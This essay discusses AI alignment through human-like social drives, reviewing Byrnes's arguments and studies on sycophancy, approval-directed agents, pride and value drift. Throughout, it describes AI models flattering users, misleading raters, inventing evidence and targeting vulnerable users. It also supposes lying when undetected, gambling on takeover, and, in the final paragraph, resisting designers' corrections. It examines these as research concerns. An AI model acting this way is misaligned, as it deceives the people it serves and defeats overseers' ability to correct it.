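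The same Japanese group then tested whether an audience changes what people do. In *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009) asked people in a scanner, for each of 78 charities, whether they would donate ¥500 (about $5) or keep it. Participants made each decision twice. In half of the sessions, they saw two strangers who seemed to be watching their choices over a video link, and in the other half, two empty chairs. The strangers were recorded actors who kept their faces still to show neither approval nor disapproval.

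The 23 participants in the analysis gave to 33.3 charities on average when they thought strangers were watching, and to 31.3 when they didn't. The audience mattered mainly for charities that participants considered moderately important. Just before a donation, the left ventral striatum was more active if the strangers were on screen, even though the charity gained the same amount.

When the researchers asked participants whether the observers had influenced them, 21 of 22 said no. Izuma and colleagues suggest that people may weigh approval without being aware of it. But the average effect was only two donations, so many who said no may have been right. The analysis also left out five people who had almost always given or almost always refused, and an audience probably matters least to people like that.

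So approval seems to make people only a little more generous than they already are without it. This experiment couldn't show what happens when approval and generosity conflict, because participants knew how important other people considered each charity.

Another experiment counts against the idea that people follow the crowd because agreement feels good. In *To Be Right or To Belong*, Mauter and Liljeholm (2025) used a multiplayer game in which choosing what the majority chose could mean earning less. Players came to favour whatever happened to be present when they won money, as expected if winning is rewarding. If agreeing with the majority were also rewarding, players should have come to favour whatever was present when they agreed. Mauter and Liljeholm found no evidence of this, although the majority did influence players' choices. They conclude that people conform by imitating others.

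This is a problem for the view that approval explains all norm-following. It is a smaller problem for Byrnes's claim that approval is rewarding, because two players can make the same choice without being pleased with each other. The effect of agreement also varied with how socially anxious the players were, so consensus may be rewarding for some people.

People may also find praise more rewarding when they have earned it. In *Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023), 34 students searched for a letter T among Ls while cartoon faces commented on their performance. One face said "Excellent! Nice" after correct answers, whether fast or slow. Another said this only after fast ones, and said "Excellent! But slow" after slow ones. The right nucleus accumbens, one of five brain regions examined, responded more to the face whose praise depended on speed.

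If that result holds up, this human trait is worth copying, because an AI that got less reward from automatic praise would have less to gain from turning someone into an uncritical admirer. But the students had practised with the faces and knew which one flattered them, and flattery is most dangerous when nobody recognises it. Even recognising it may not protect people. Fujiwara and colleagues cite one study in which flattery from a computer made people as willing to do a task as sincere praise did, and another in which flattery persuaded customers who could tell it was insincere.

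### How approval and benefit come apart

We can describe the incentive problem exactly by splitting approval into two parts:

approval = benefit + error

If a judge overrates or underrates every action by the same amount, an AI that wants the judge's approval will still choose the most beneficial action. But it will choose a worse action over a better one if the judge overrates the worse one, relative to the better one, by more than the difference in their benefits. Wanting approval therefore leads to helping people only as long as the judge can tell which actions are better.

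Suppose that Peter, two weeks after his operation, tells an AI that he plans to start lifting heavy weights again. It has three options, scored here with invented numbers:

| What the AI does | Peter's approval today | Peter's approval a year later | Benefit to Peter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him that the plan will damage his back | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Tells him that the plan is brave and sensible | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
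| Gradually teaches him to distrust his surgeon and admire whatever the AI says | +0.1 | +1 | −0.8 |

An AI that wants Peter's approval today will flatter him, even though the honest answer would benefit him more. He overrates the flattery by 1.1 and underrates the honest answer by 0.9. Together, these errors favor the flattery by 2, which is more than the honest answer's 1.3 advantage in benefit.

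A year later, Peter can tell from how his back feels which advice was good, and he makes almost no errors about the first two options. If these were the only options, designers could solve the problem by waiting a year before asking him to rate the AI. But an AI that cares about his approval a year from now has a year to change him, and the third option will get it the highest rating.

For this reason, Byrnes says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AI motivated by immediate approval will be sycophantic and one motivated by eventual approval will brainwash people. The problem gets worse as AIs become more capable, because a more capable AI has more options, and Peter being badly wrong about just one of them is enough to cause the problem.

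People also try to change who judges them, usually by finding others who are more likely to approve. Byrnes says that if his friends disapproved of his interests, he would stop talking about them, and might drift away and make friends who found those interests cool. Powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers, who flatter them even more because they want approval themselves. Even Byrnes, who considers himself unusually frank, has felt a strong urge to please the few famous people he admires when he meets them.

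### Language models trained on approval

Companies have trained chatbots on human approval for years. In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same message and say which is better. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and the company then trains the chatbot to give replies that the second model scores highly.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five chatbots tended to praise a piece of writing more if the user said he liked it, and to abandon correct answers when the user questioned them. In the human judgements used in training, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. People also sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Approval wasn't the only cause, though, since one model was already somewhat sycophantic before its training on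 human judgements began.

Training a model on human approval can make people misjudge its answers more often without making the answers better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models this way to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and gave people three to ten minutes to check the results. After training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. The models had learned, for example, to invent evidence and to write code that was hard to check.

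Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This would be hard to detect, because a company that checked a random sample of conversations would see mostly good behaviour. Some attempts to fix the problem made the manipulation subtler.

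OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update that made its model GPT-4o too flattering and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in trials with users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It said it would add such tests.

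Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both approval and something closer to benefit. They found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated this advice as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. The researchers measured people's intentions rather than what happened to their relationships, but the results closely resemble the second row of the table.

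All of these models are old, and their successors may flatter people less. The studies are still good evidence about the incentive, because they show that rewarding a model for approval will teach it to exploit the judge's errors, even if no programmer intends it.

They are weaker evidence about what an AI with Approval Reward would want. In training, people's ratings adjust the model, which may leave it with a habit of writing flattering text but no interest in what anyone thinks of it. The ratings usually stop after training. Anna's approval drive, by contrast, works all the time and depends on her own idea of how Peter feels. It rewards her thoughts as well as her actions, and it gives more weight to some people than to others.

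These differences could make a drive for approval safer or more dangerous. Anna can feel ashamed of a lie before she tells it, because she can imagine what a friend would think. A chatbot whose raters see only its finished answers gets no such warning from them. But an AI that wanted approval could look for new ways to get it, while a chatbot with a habit of flattery might only repeat the kinds that had worked in training.

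### Asking the judge first

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed an AI that uses human approval without trying to win it. This "approval-directed agent" estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

An approval-directed agent judges a plan by what Hugh, the person who rates it, would think of the plan now. An AI that wants to please Hugh cares instead about the rating he eventually gives, which it can raise by deceiving him. For example, a plan to brainwash Hugh would delight him once he was brainwashed, but he would rate it terribly today. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes follows the AI safety researcher Abram Demski in comparing the approval-directed agent to an AI that judges plans by its current goals and so has no reason to tamper with its own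 reward.

Suppose Peter is the judge and would understand each of the AI's three options if he thought about it. He might give the AI +0.4 for telling him a truth that will save his back, −0.5 for praising a plan that will injure him, and −0.9 for turning him against his surgeon. The honest answer now scores highest, although Peter won't enjoy hearing it.

Christiano also expected such an AI to fail gracefully. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the AI will do a mediocre job, but it won't pursue a mistaken goal against his wishes.

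The way Hugh gives his ratings can still lead the AI to take bad risks. In one of Christiano's examples, the AI has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the AI takes a risk that a sensible driver would not. Hugh should rate a detour almost as highly as crossing even when the bridge is sound, because it is only slightly worse. If he gives it 0.995 in that case, its expected rating is about 0.995, which is higher than that of crossing, so the AI takes the detour.

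A more basic difficulty is that nobody could rate every plan an AI considers. Byrnes points out that even one person in ordinary life considers millions of plans a year. The AI would therefore have to rely on a learned model of Hugh, so its choices would reflect the model's errors as well as Hugh's.

Hugh also has to understand the plans, and if the AI is inventing new technology, some of its ideas will mean nothing to him. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* lists some replies. The AI could use the ratings Hugh would give if he had powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time to think or the benefit of hindsight. It could also help him become a better judge. But an AI that teaches Hugh how to judge its plans could also influence his judgement, so its advice has to be trustworthy from the start.

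Critics have argued that an AI that searches through a huge number of long plans may find one whose description alone would persuade Hugh to approve of something terrible. One reply is to have the AI ask about one action at a time. This makes it harder to hide a persuasive argument in a plan, but it may also obscure the actions' combined effect. For example, Peter might not object to a single remark that surgeons can be overcautious, but a hundred such remarks could make him stop listening to his own surgeon.

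### Pride in honesty

Byrnes doesn't think the algorithms Christiano suggested for building these agents would work well, but he thinks human pride already does something similar. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and sees a way to trick him into believing that Alex is honest. The trick would please Hugh, who would never find out. But when Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan then feels bad, and Alex probably drops it.

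So the judgment that matters here is Alex's own, and he makes it before he carries out the plan. Byrnes claims only that pride counts against the plan, even if Alex is very confident that he would succeed. Alex might still have stronger reasons to go ahead. Whether such pride depends on a lingering fear of getting caught is a separate question.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that nothing corrects Alex's imagined version of his hero, Hugh, if it is wrong. Unlike the real Hugh, it can't be surprised, change its mind or notice that Alex's advice isn't working. It is based only on what Alex knows, and Alex may have misunderstood Hugh. Byrnes notes that what matters is whether Alex *believes* Hugh values honesty. Another commenter wondered whether an AI might seek approval from the other AIs it worked with and adopt their values instead of ours. Byrnes answered that he had no plan for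 building a safe AI on this basis, and was interested in pride because it shows something a brain can do.

The imagined judge also has to value the right things. Research suggests that pride can go with dishonesty as well as honesty. Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm (2023), in *Pride*, distinguish "authentic" pride, feeling accomplished and confident, from "hubristic" pride, feeling arrogant and conceited. People prone to authentic pride tend to be more agreeable and conscientious, while those prone to hubristic pride are more likely to lie to get ahead when their abilities won't earn them high status. Studies in China and South Korea have found the same two kinds.

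These are correlations, so they don't show that either kind of pride makes people behave well or badly. Some evidence suggests that people tend to feel authentic pride after a success they attribute to their effort and hubristic pride after one they attribute to their talent, but Tracy and colleagues report that one set of studies failed to find this. If this pattern is real, it might matter whether people praised an AI for checking its work or for being brilliant.

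Pride in being helpful might not prevent flattery either. Byrnes points out that most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who is wrong, and would rather agree to disagree. An AI proud of being helpful in this ordinary sense would let Peter keep his plan for the weights. Byrnes wants an AI that is proud of being honest and correct, even when this makes it annoying.

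### Two routes to pride

Byrnes describes two routes by which designers might produce that kind of pride, using the example of a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, so he takes up wine to win their approval and comes to feel proud of what he knows. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine, and his enthusiasm gradually becomes part of how he sees himself.

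The person-first route lets designers choose whose approval counts, which seems to make the AI easier to control, but they can't choose what it learns from that approval. Suppose Hugh approves of 100 answers that all seem honest, though only 90 are. Because seeming honest accounts for more of the AI's rewards than being honest does, Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest, and to lie whenever lying works better. He also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn, because the AI is already learning to predict what people do next, and how it comes across affects that. Designers could try to lock in its motives before it discovered deception, but he doubts that it would learn sincere honesty first.

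On the desire-first route, the AI would innately dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things. This wouldn't be enough to make it safe, since a ruthless AI would also want to understand the world and could keep what it learned to itself. The AI would also have to become proud of *sharing* the truth, and Byrnes suggests two ways this could happen.

Admiration is one influence on whose approval people want. If Bob enjoys seeing somebody talk excitedly about wine, he starts to admire that person. He can then imagine being approved of by someone new, who already loves wine. In the same way, an AI that loved understanding things might come to admire people who explain them clearly, and feel proud when it explained things clearly too.

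Enthusiasm can also make people feel that others share it. Byrnes knows an eight-year-old boy who begs Byrnes to watch him beat the last enemy in a video game. Byrnes watches but tells him bluntly and repeatedly that he doesn't care, and the boy still beams and thanks him. The boy loves the game, so he seems to feel that anyone watching must love it too. Byrnes notices a similar feeling in himself, that his readers must be as excited as he is by every detail of his technical posts.

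This sort of mistake could be useful if it makes an AI want to share what it discovers. But if the mistake depends on a false belief about what other people enjoy, a smart AI will correct the belief and may lose the motive to share. Byrnes now leans towards thinking the mistake comes from some kind of interference between thoughts rather than a false belief, in which case it might last. He hasn't worked out the details and regards this as an important open question.

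He prefers the desire-first route and openly says it would give an AI a temperament like his own. He hates being confused, is scrupulous about honesty, and says he is hardly bothered when his disagreement annoys someone, as long as he is confident he is right. It is reasonable to look for a motive in people who seem to have it, but he may be wrong about where his honesty comes from, and many people who love understanding things also love to seem cleverer than they are.

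The desire-first route doesn't remove the wish for approval, because Bob's pride still depends on admirers, even if they are imaginary. Byrnes would also keep some desire for approval from real people. The AI is supposed to share its discoveries with them, and he thinks wanting their approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones. He admits that this leaves a messy balance between motives and calls the arrangement "crazy and convoluted". He can't decide whether that is a reason to distrust it or a sign of a simpler underlying idea that nobody has found.

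Even if it works, it produces an AI that wants to tell people the truth, which is different from wanting things to go well for them. Such an AI would tell Peter that lifting weights will damage his back. If he thanked it and went to the gym anyway, it might be satisfied, unless it also had some sympathy for him.

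## Would human-like concern survive a great imbalance of power?

An AI with some sympathy for people and some pride in its honesty might treat them well only as long as they could switch it off. Human decency developed among people of roughly equal power. When someone lies at work, their colleagues can find out, tell one another and stop trusting them. People might have no such power over a vastly more capable AI, so we need to know how much of its good behaviour would depend on that power.

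### When getting caught stops mattering

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about this too. Byrnes tends to picture himself getting caught when he is tempted to lie, and the pessimist points out that he does so only because getting caught seems possible.

In its simplest form, the argument is that fear of exposure prevents a lie only while

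chance of being caught × shame > gain from lying

Suppose Anna forgot to post Peter's sick-pay form and could blame the postal service. To use invented numbers, the lie would spare her 2 units of his annoyance, and getting caught would cost her 20 units of shame:

| Chance of being caught | Expected shame | Does fear prevent the lie? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | Yes |
| 11% | 2.2 | Just |
| 1% | 0.2 | No |
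| One in a million | 0.00002 | No |

Making Anna more prone to shame would help only up to a point. If her chance of being caught were one in a million, her shame would have to exceed 2 million units to outweigh a gain of 2 units.

Power also affects the other terms. An AI might gain control of a company or a country by lying, and people who caught it might be unable to do anything about it. The pessimist expects such an AI to find plans for which getting caught is barely conceivable. An AI that wanted admiration might go beyond brainwashing people and alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. He concludes that the wish for approval can produce cooperation among people of comparable power but can't make a superintelligence nice to us.

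One possible remedy is to make the AI very averse to risk. A commenter on Byrnes's post, drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, argues that such an AI would accept a small, reliable payment rather than gamble on taking over the world. If the payment gives it 99% of the satisfaction that ruling the world would, and a failed takeover gives it none, it will cooperate unless a takeover has more than a 99% chance of success.

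That would be a big improvement over an AI that gambled at even odds. But it still relies on the AI's fear of failure, and a sufficiently capable AI might have a 99.9% chance of success. Byrnes also objects that an AI so keen on a reliable payment may tell people what pleases them instead of giving honest advice they might reject. In his view, fear of getting caught is very different from niceness, because a ruthless AI with that fear would wait for a better plan.

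### Giving when nobody can know

Economists have studied how people behave when they have almost no chance of being found out. In a dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) reported that the most common offer was half in then-recent experiments with this and a similar game.

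Those people might have been generous because the experimenter could see their choices. So in a study published in 1994, Hoffman's group hid each decision from the experimenter too. Participants took an envelope of dollar bills and blank slips of paper to a private spot and removed a mixture of the two, so that every returned envelope was equally thick.

They gave less under these conditions. *What's in a Name*, a later paper on anonymity in such games, cites this study and a 1996 study by the same group as evidence that people's giving depends on whether they think the experimenter can observe them. But many still gave something. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) reports that people with complete anonymity shared the money about 40% of the time. A summary by the Experimental Economics Center (2006) says that a few participants in the original study gave considerable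 sums, but notes that they were all undergraduates at one university and may have learned similar social habits.

Cherry and his colleagues suspected that people are generous with money they haven't earned. They had participants earn the money by answering exam questions before deciding how much to share. When the participants' decisions were also anonymous, nearly all of them kept everything.

A dictator game is a poor test of compassion, since the stranger is usually another student with no particular need for the money. People volunteered to help Janet, the lonely student in Batson's experiments, just as much in private. So concern for someone in need may survive secrecy better than generosity towards someone who is doing fine. Neither kind of experiment shows what people would do if they could gain a great deal by harming someone in secret.

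### What power does to people

Unlike an anonymous giver, a powerful person can often be identified, but he may have nothing to fear. He may also stop paying attention to people whose goodwill he no longer needs.

Three studies are often cited as evidence that power weakens empathy. In one, from 2006, Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked people to recall a time when they held power over someone, or when someone held power over them. The participants then drew a letter E on their own foreheads, which tests perspective-taking rather than kindness. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw the E so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them.

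Gerben van Kleef's group (2008) came closer to measuring compassion. Pairs of strangers told each other about experiences that had made them suffer, and people who generally felt more powerful responded with less distress and less compassion. The researchers didn't give anyone power, though, so perhaps being less easily moved leads people to feel more powerful. In 2014, Jeremy Hogeveen and his colleagues used magnetic pulses to measure how strongly people's motor systems responded to a video of a hand squeezing a ball. The response was weaker in people who had written about having power.

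The replication record is poor. Many Labs 3, a large project that repeated the letter-E experiment at many universities, found no effect of power. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* (2016) found that recalling power did not make people less inclined to copy the movements they saw. It measured reaction times rather than responses to magnetic pulses, so it isn't a direct replication of Hogeveen's experiment, but the two should give similar results if power makes people less responsive to others.

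The method has also failed elsewhere. In a 2012 study, people made to feel powerful played golf and darts much better, but *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found that power may have little or no effect on such skills. Researchers still use the recall task. *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (2026), for example, tests whether people feel less empathy after writing roughly 200 words on a time they controlled or influenced others.

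Writing a 200-word essay about having power isn't much like ruling a country. *Closing the gender gap in competitiveness through priming* reports a check that the essays worked, in which people rated their power at 6.22 out of 9 if they had written about having control and 3.41 if they had written about someone else having it. But they were rating how powerful they had felt in the situation they described. A person can remember being powerful at a summer job without feeling powerful in the laboratory, where an experimenter is telling him what to do. So we can learn little about real power from these experiments, even if they replicate.

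Historical cases involve real power, but they aren't controlled experiments. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee's critics would point to the opponents his government detained without trial. Lee also had to win elections and keep the support of colleagues and foreign investors, so his example doesn't show how a person behaves when nobody can stop them.

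King Leopold II of Belgium may be more informative, because he ruled two countries on very different terms. In Belgium he shared power with a parliament and signed a law restricting child labour. In the Congo, which he ran as a private possession, his agents used hostage-taking, mutilation and murder to make people collect rubber. This looks like evidence that restraints on his power made the difference, but he never visited the Congo, and racism and distance would have weakened his concern for its people even if his power there had been limited.

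Rulers are also unusual, since people who badly want power are more likely to get it, so we can't conclude from tyrants that power would ruin Anna. But even the worst tyrants needed obedient soldiers and had to sleep. A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* suggests that the people who make the world better may do so partly because of limits like these, including limited intelligence. He adds that designers couldn't rely on keeping an AI limited, because somebody would copy the design and remove the limit.

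### Pride without an audience

The optimist replies that fear of exposure doesn't explain all good behaviour. Some people are guided by what Jesus, or even a cartoon character, would think of them. A cartoon character can't catch people lying, and people don't try to brainwash the character into liking them. The pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, and the optimist replies that this is very uncommon.

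Byrnes also examines his own fear of being caught in a lie. He feels it even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them. If he were mainly afraid of displeasing people, he should be more afraid of disagreeing than of being caught in such a lie. He concludes that he is really afraid of failing to be honest and correct, qualities he takes pride in.

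We can add this to the inequality. A person will avoid lying if

(chance of being caught × shame) + discomfort at being a liar > gain from lying

If Anna's discomfort at lying is 3 and her gain from it is 2, she will tell Peter the truth about the form even when she is certain she wouldn't be caught. But if the lie would gain her 50, her pride won't be enough to keep her honest. Pride doesn't depend on the chance of being caught, so an AI could have it too, but the AI might also have far more to gain from lying.

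Introspection is weak evidence, as Byrnes warns elsewhere. A person who was often punished for lying as a child might fear lying even when there was no danger of punishment, and then describe the fear as pride. Byrnes accepts that pride is deeply connected to other people's approval over a lifetime. But he claims it can still lead people to do what they think is right when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it.

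Sympathy doesn't depend on the risk of being found out either. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being called Omega who offers him a series of bargains that would harm aliens too far away ever to affect us. On the first day, he can spare 100,000 people from HIV if one alien gets a speck of dust in its eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, Omega offers his wife a small bubble tea if he vaporises a planet of billions of happy aliens. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know.

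If an AI's reward depends only on what its programmers can observe, and it gains by breaking a small rule without being caught, it learns that breaking rules undetected is worthwhile and may go on to break bigger ones. Byrnes doesn't learn the equivalent lesson from Omega because his reward depends on what he is thinking. When he thinks about the aliens suffering, he feels bad at once, just as he would if he stubbed his toe. An AI with a copy of this drive would receive negative reward for a harm that only it knew about, unless it found a way not to think about its victims.

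The pessimist accepts that pride may work for a while, but thinks it needs occasional contact with reality. People who are cut off from others or have unchecked power sometimes start behaving strangely or badly. The optimist suggests finding out why people need this contact and, if some setting in the brain is responsible, choosing a different setting for the AI.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain set-ups. That seems a fair conclusion from a few examples of human integrity. They show that pride can persist in some people once the fear of exposure is gone, but those people faced ordinary temptations. Designers would need pride to persist reliably in an AI whose temptations were far greater.

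### How outcomes could wear down norms

Even if an AI keeps its pride, it will still want certain outcomes, such as people being happy, and these desires may conflict with its wish to behave well. The pessimist worries that the desires about outcomes will eventually override that wish.

He compares this to the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If designers forbid an AI's favourite route to a goal, it will look for the most similar route they haven't forbidden. An AI that wants everyone to be blissful while respecting social norms wouldn't force people into experience machines, but it might help to change the norms gradually.

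Suppose people think an hour a day in the machine is normal, and every year they accept 10% more than the year before. If the AI never offers more than people currently accept, it will never break a norm, but the accepted amount will pass 24 hours a day in the thirty-fourth year. The AI needn't have planned this. Each year, it might only have preferred the most generous offer that nobody would mind.

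The optimist thinks this underestimates pride. An AI that was proud of respecting people would notice that its behaviour was gradually changing what they accepted, see that as bad and stop. The pessimist objects that this is inconsistent. The optimist had called pride safe because it is about how the AI acts and not about how the world turns out, but his reply requires the AI to consider its effects decades ahead.

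The optimist answers that an AI that thinks of its life as a story can care about both treating people well today and steering them towards a good future, because both can belong to a story it likes. The pessimist replies that the two will still conflict sometimes, and nothing guarantees that the AI will then give the future enough weight. The optimist says he claimed only that the plan might work.

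Byrnes concludes that the problem can be solved in principle, contrary to what the pessimist claimed, but could still arise in practice if designers get the balance wrong. Much depends on what the AI is proud of. An AI that is proud of never breaking a norm won't be troubled by 34 years of small steps, whereas one that is proud of never steering people towards something they would reject today should be troubled by the first few. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so the second AI might also refuse to tell them anything that could improve their norms.

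*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's restraints needn't resemble human virtue, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. It acknowledges that this doesn't remove the worry that the AI will find a harmful strategy its restraints don't block. An AI that influences a whole society for decades will also meet many situations, and its restraints would have to work in all the dangerous ones.

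### Should an AI's desires keep changing?

In the argument about pride, the pessimist thinks people need occasional contact with reality for a deep reason, which comes from what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Designers would face this dilemma when deciding whether to keep correcting an AI's label for human happiness, but it affects any system that learns what to want from a signal of good and bad.

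If somebody tells Anna that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, her beliefs change but her desires don't. A useful AI has to keep learning facts like this, so the dilemma is only whether its desires should keep changing too.

If they do, they will match the reward more and more closely, including its mistakes. Suppose an AI starts out valuing a lie at −1, but each undetected lie earns it a reward of 0.2. With the learning rule used for Anna's button and a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate rises to −0.76 after the first lie and −0.57 after the second. After the ninth it is above zero, so the AI has lost its aversion to lying.

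An AI that dislikes lying might never tell those nine lies. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI could avoid tempting experiences for the same reason. This works only if the AI sees the danger in time. Its first few lies might be borderline cases that it doesn't count as lies, such as leaving an awkward fact out of a report.

Designers could instead stop the updates once the AI dislikes lying, but in time that dislike might no longer cover everything they intended. Suppose the AI learned to feel bad about saying false things. Years later, it might know a million true facts about Peter's back and be able to make him believe almost anything by choosing which ten to mention. Its aversion to saying false things might not respond to this new way of deceiving him.

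People seem to combine the two approaches, since in Byrnes's theory the predictors behind sympathy learn only some of the time. He used to think that pausing this learning was itself closely connected to not being ruthless, but he now thinks that was a mistake, because a pause alone produces things like phobias. It matters more that the reward depends on the right thing. In Omega's case, the reward depends on whether Omega *believes* the aliens are happy.

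Byrnes's second dilemma, about "value drift", is the same one designers face when deciding whom an AI should care about. Leaving the AI's values open to change makes it unpredictable, but fixing them makes it brittle. This applies even to a belief as basic as "torture is bad". An AI with a fixed definition of torture might forbid a painful treatment that patients ask for, and permit a new kind of cruelty that falls outside the definition.

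For a while, Byrnes would reject one plan because of one side of a dilemma, then reject its replacement because of the other side. He began to suspect that alignment had no good solution. He now thinks this was a mistake, because humanity would face both dilemmas even if nobody could build AGI. Our descendants' values will either change in ways we can't foresee or stay fixed while the world changes around them.

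He still leans towards letting the AI's reactions keep updating and leaving its values open, as human societies do. He would also start with an AI that only studies the situation and advises people, which would postpone some of the changes that new technology brings. But he thinks an AI could still drastically change its view of the world just by doing philosophy.

The comparison with human societies is less reassuring when one party has most of the power. If one person's values become terrible, other people's values will probably change in different ways, and those people can argue with that person or stop them. Nobody could do that to an AI in sole control of the world.

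Such an AI might also make the choice itself. In *Perils*, Byrnes describes a man who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament and would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because his project would then fail. He expects AIs to resist changes to their desires for the same reason by default, though not inevitably. This resistance would help protect any concern the AI already had for people, as Hinton hopes. But if its designers had made a mistake, the AI would resist their corrections too, and it might be powerful enough to succeed.
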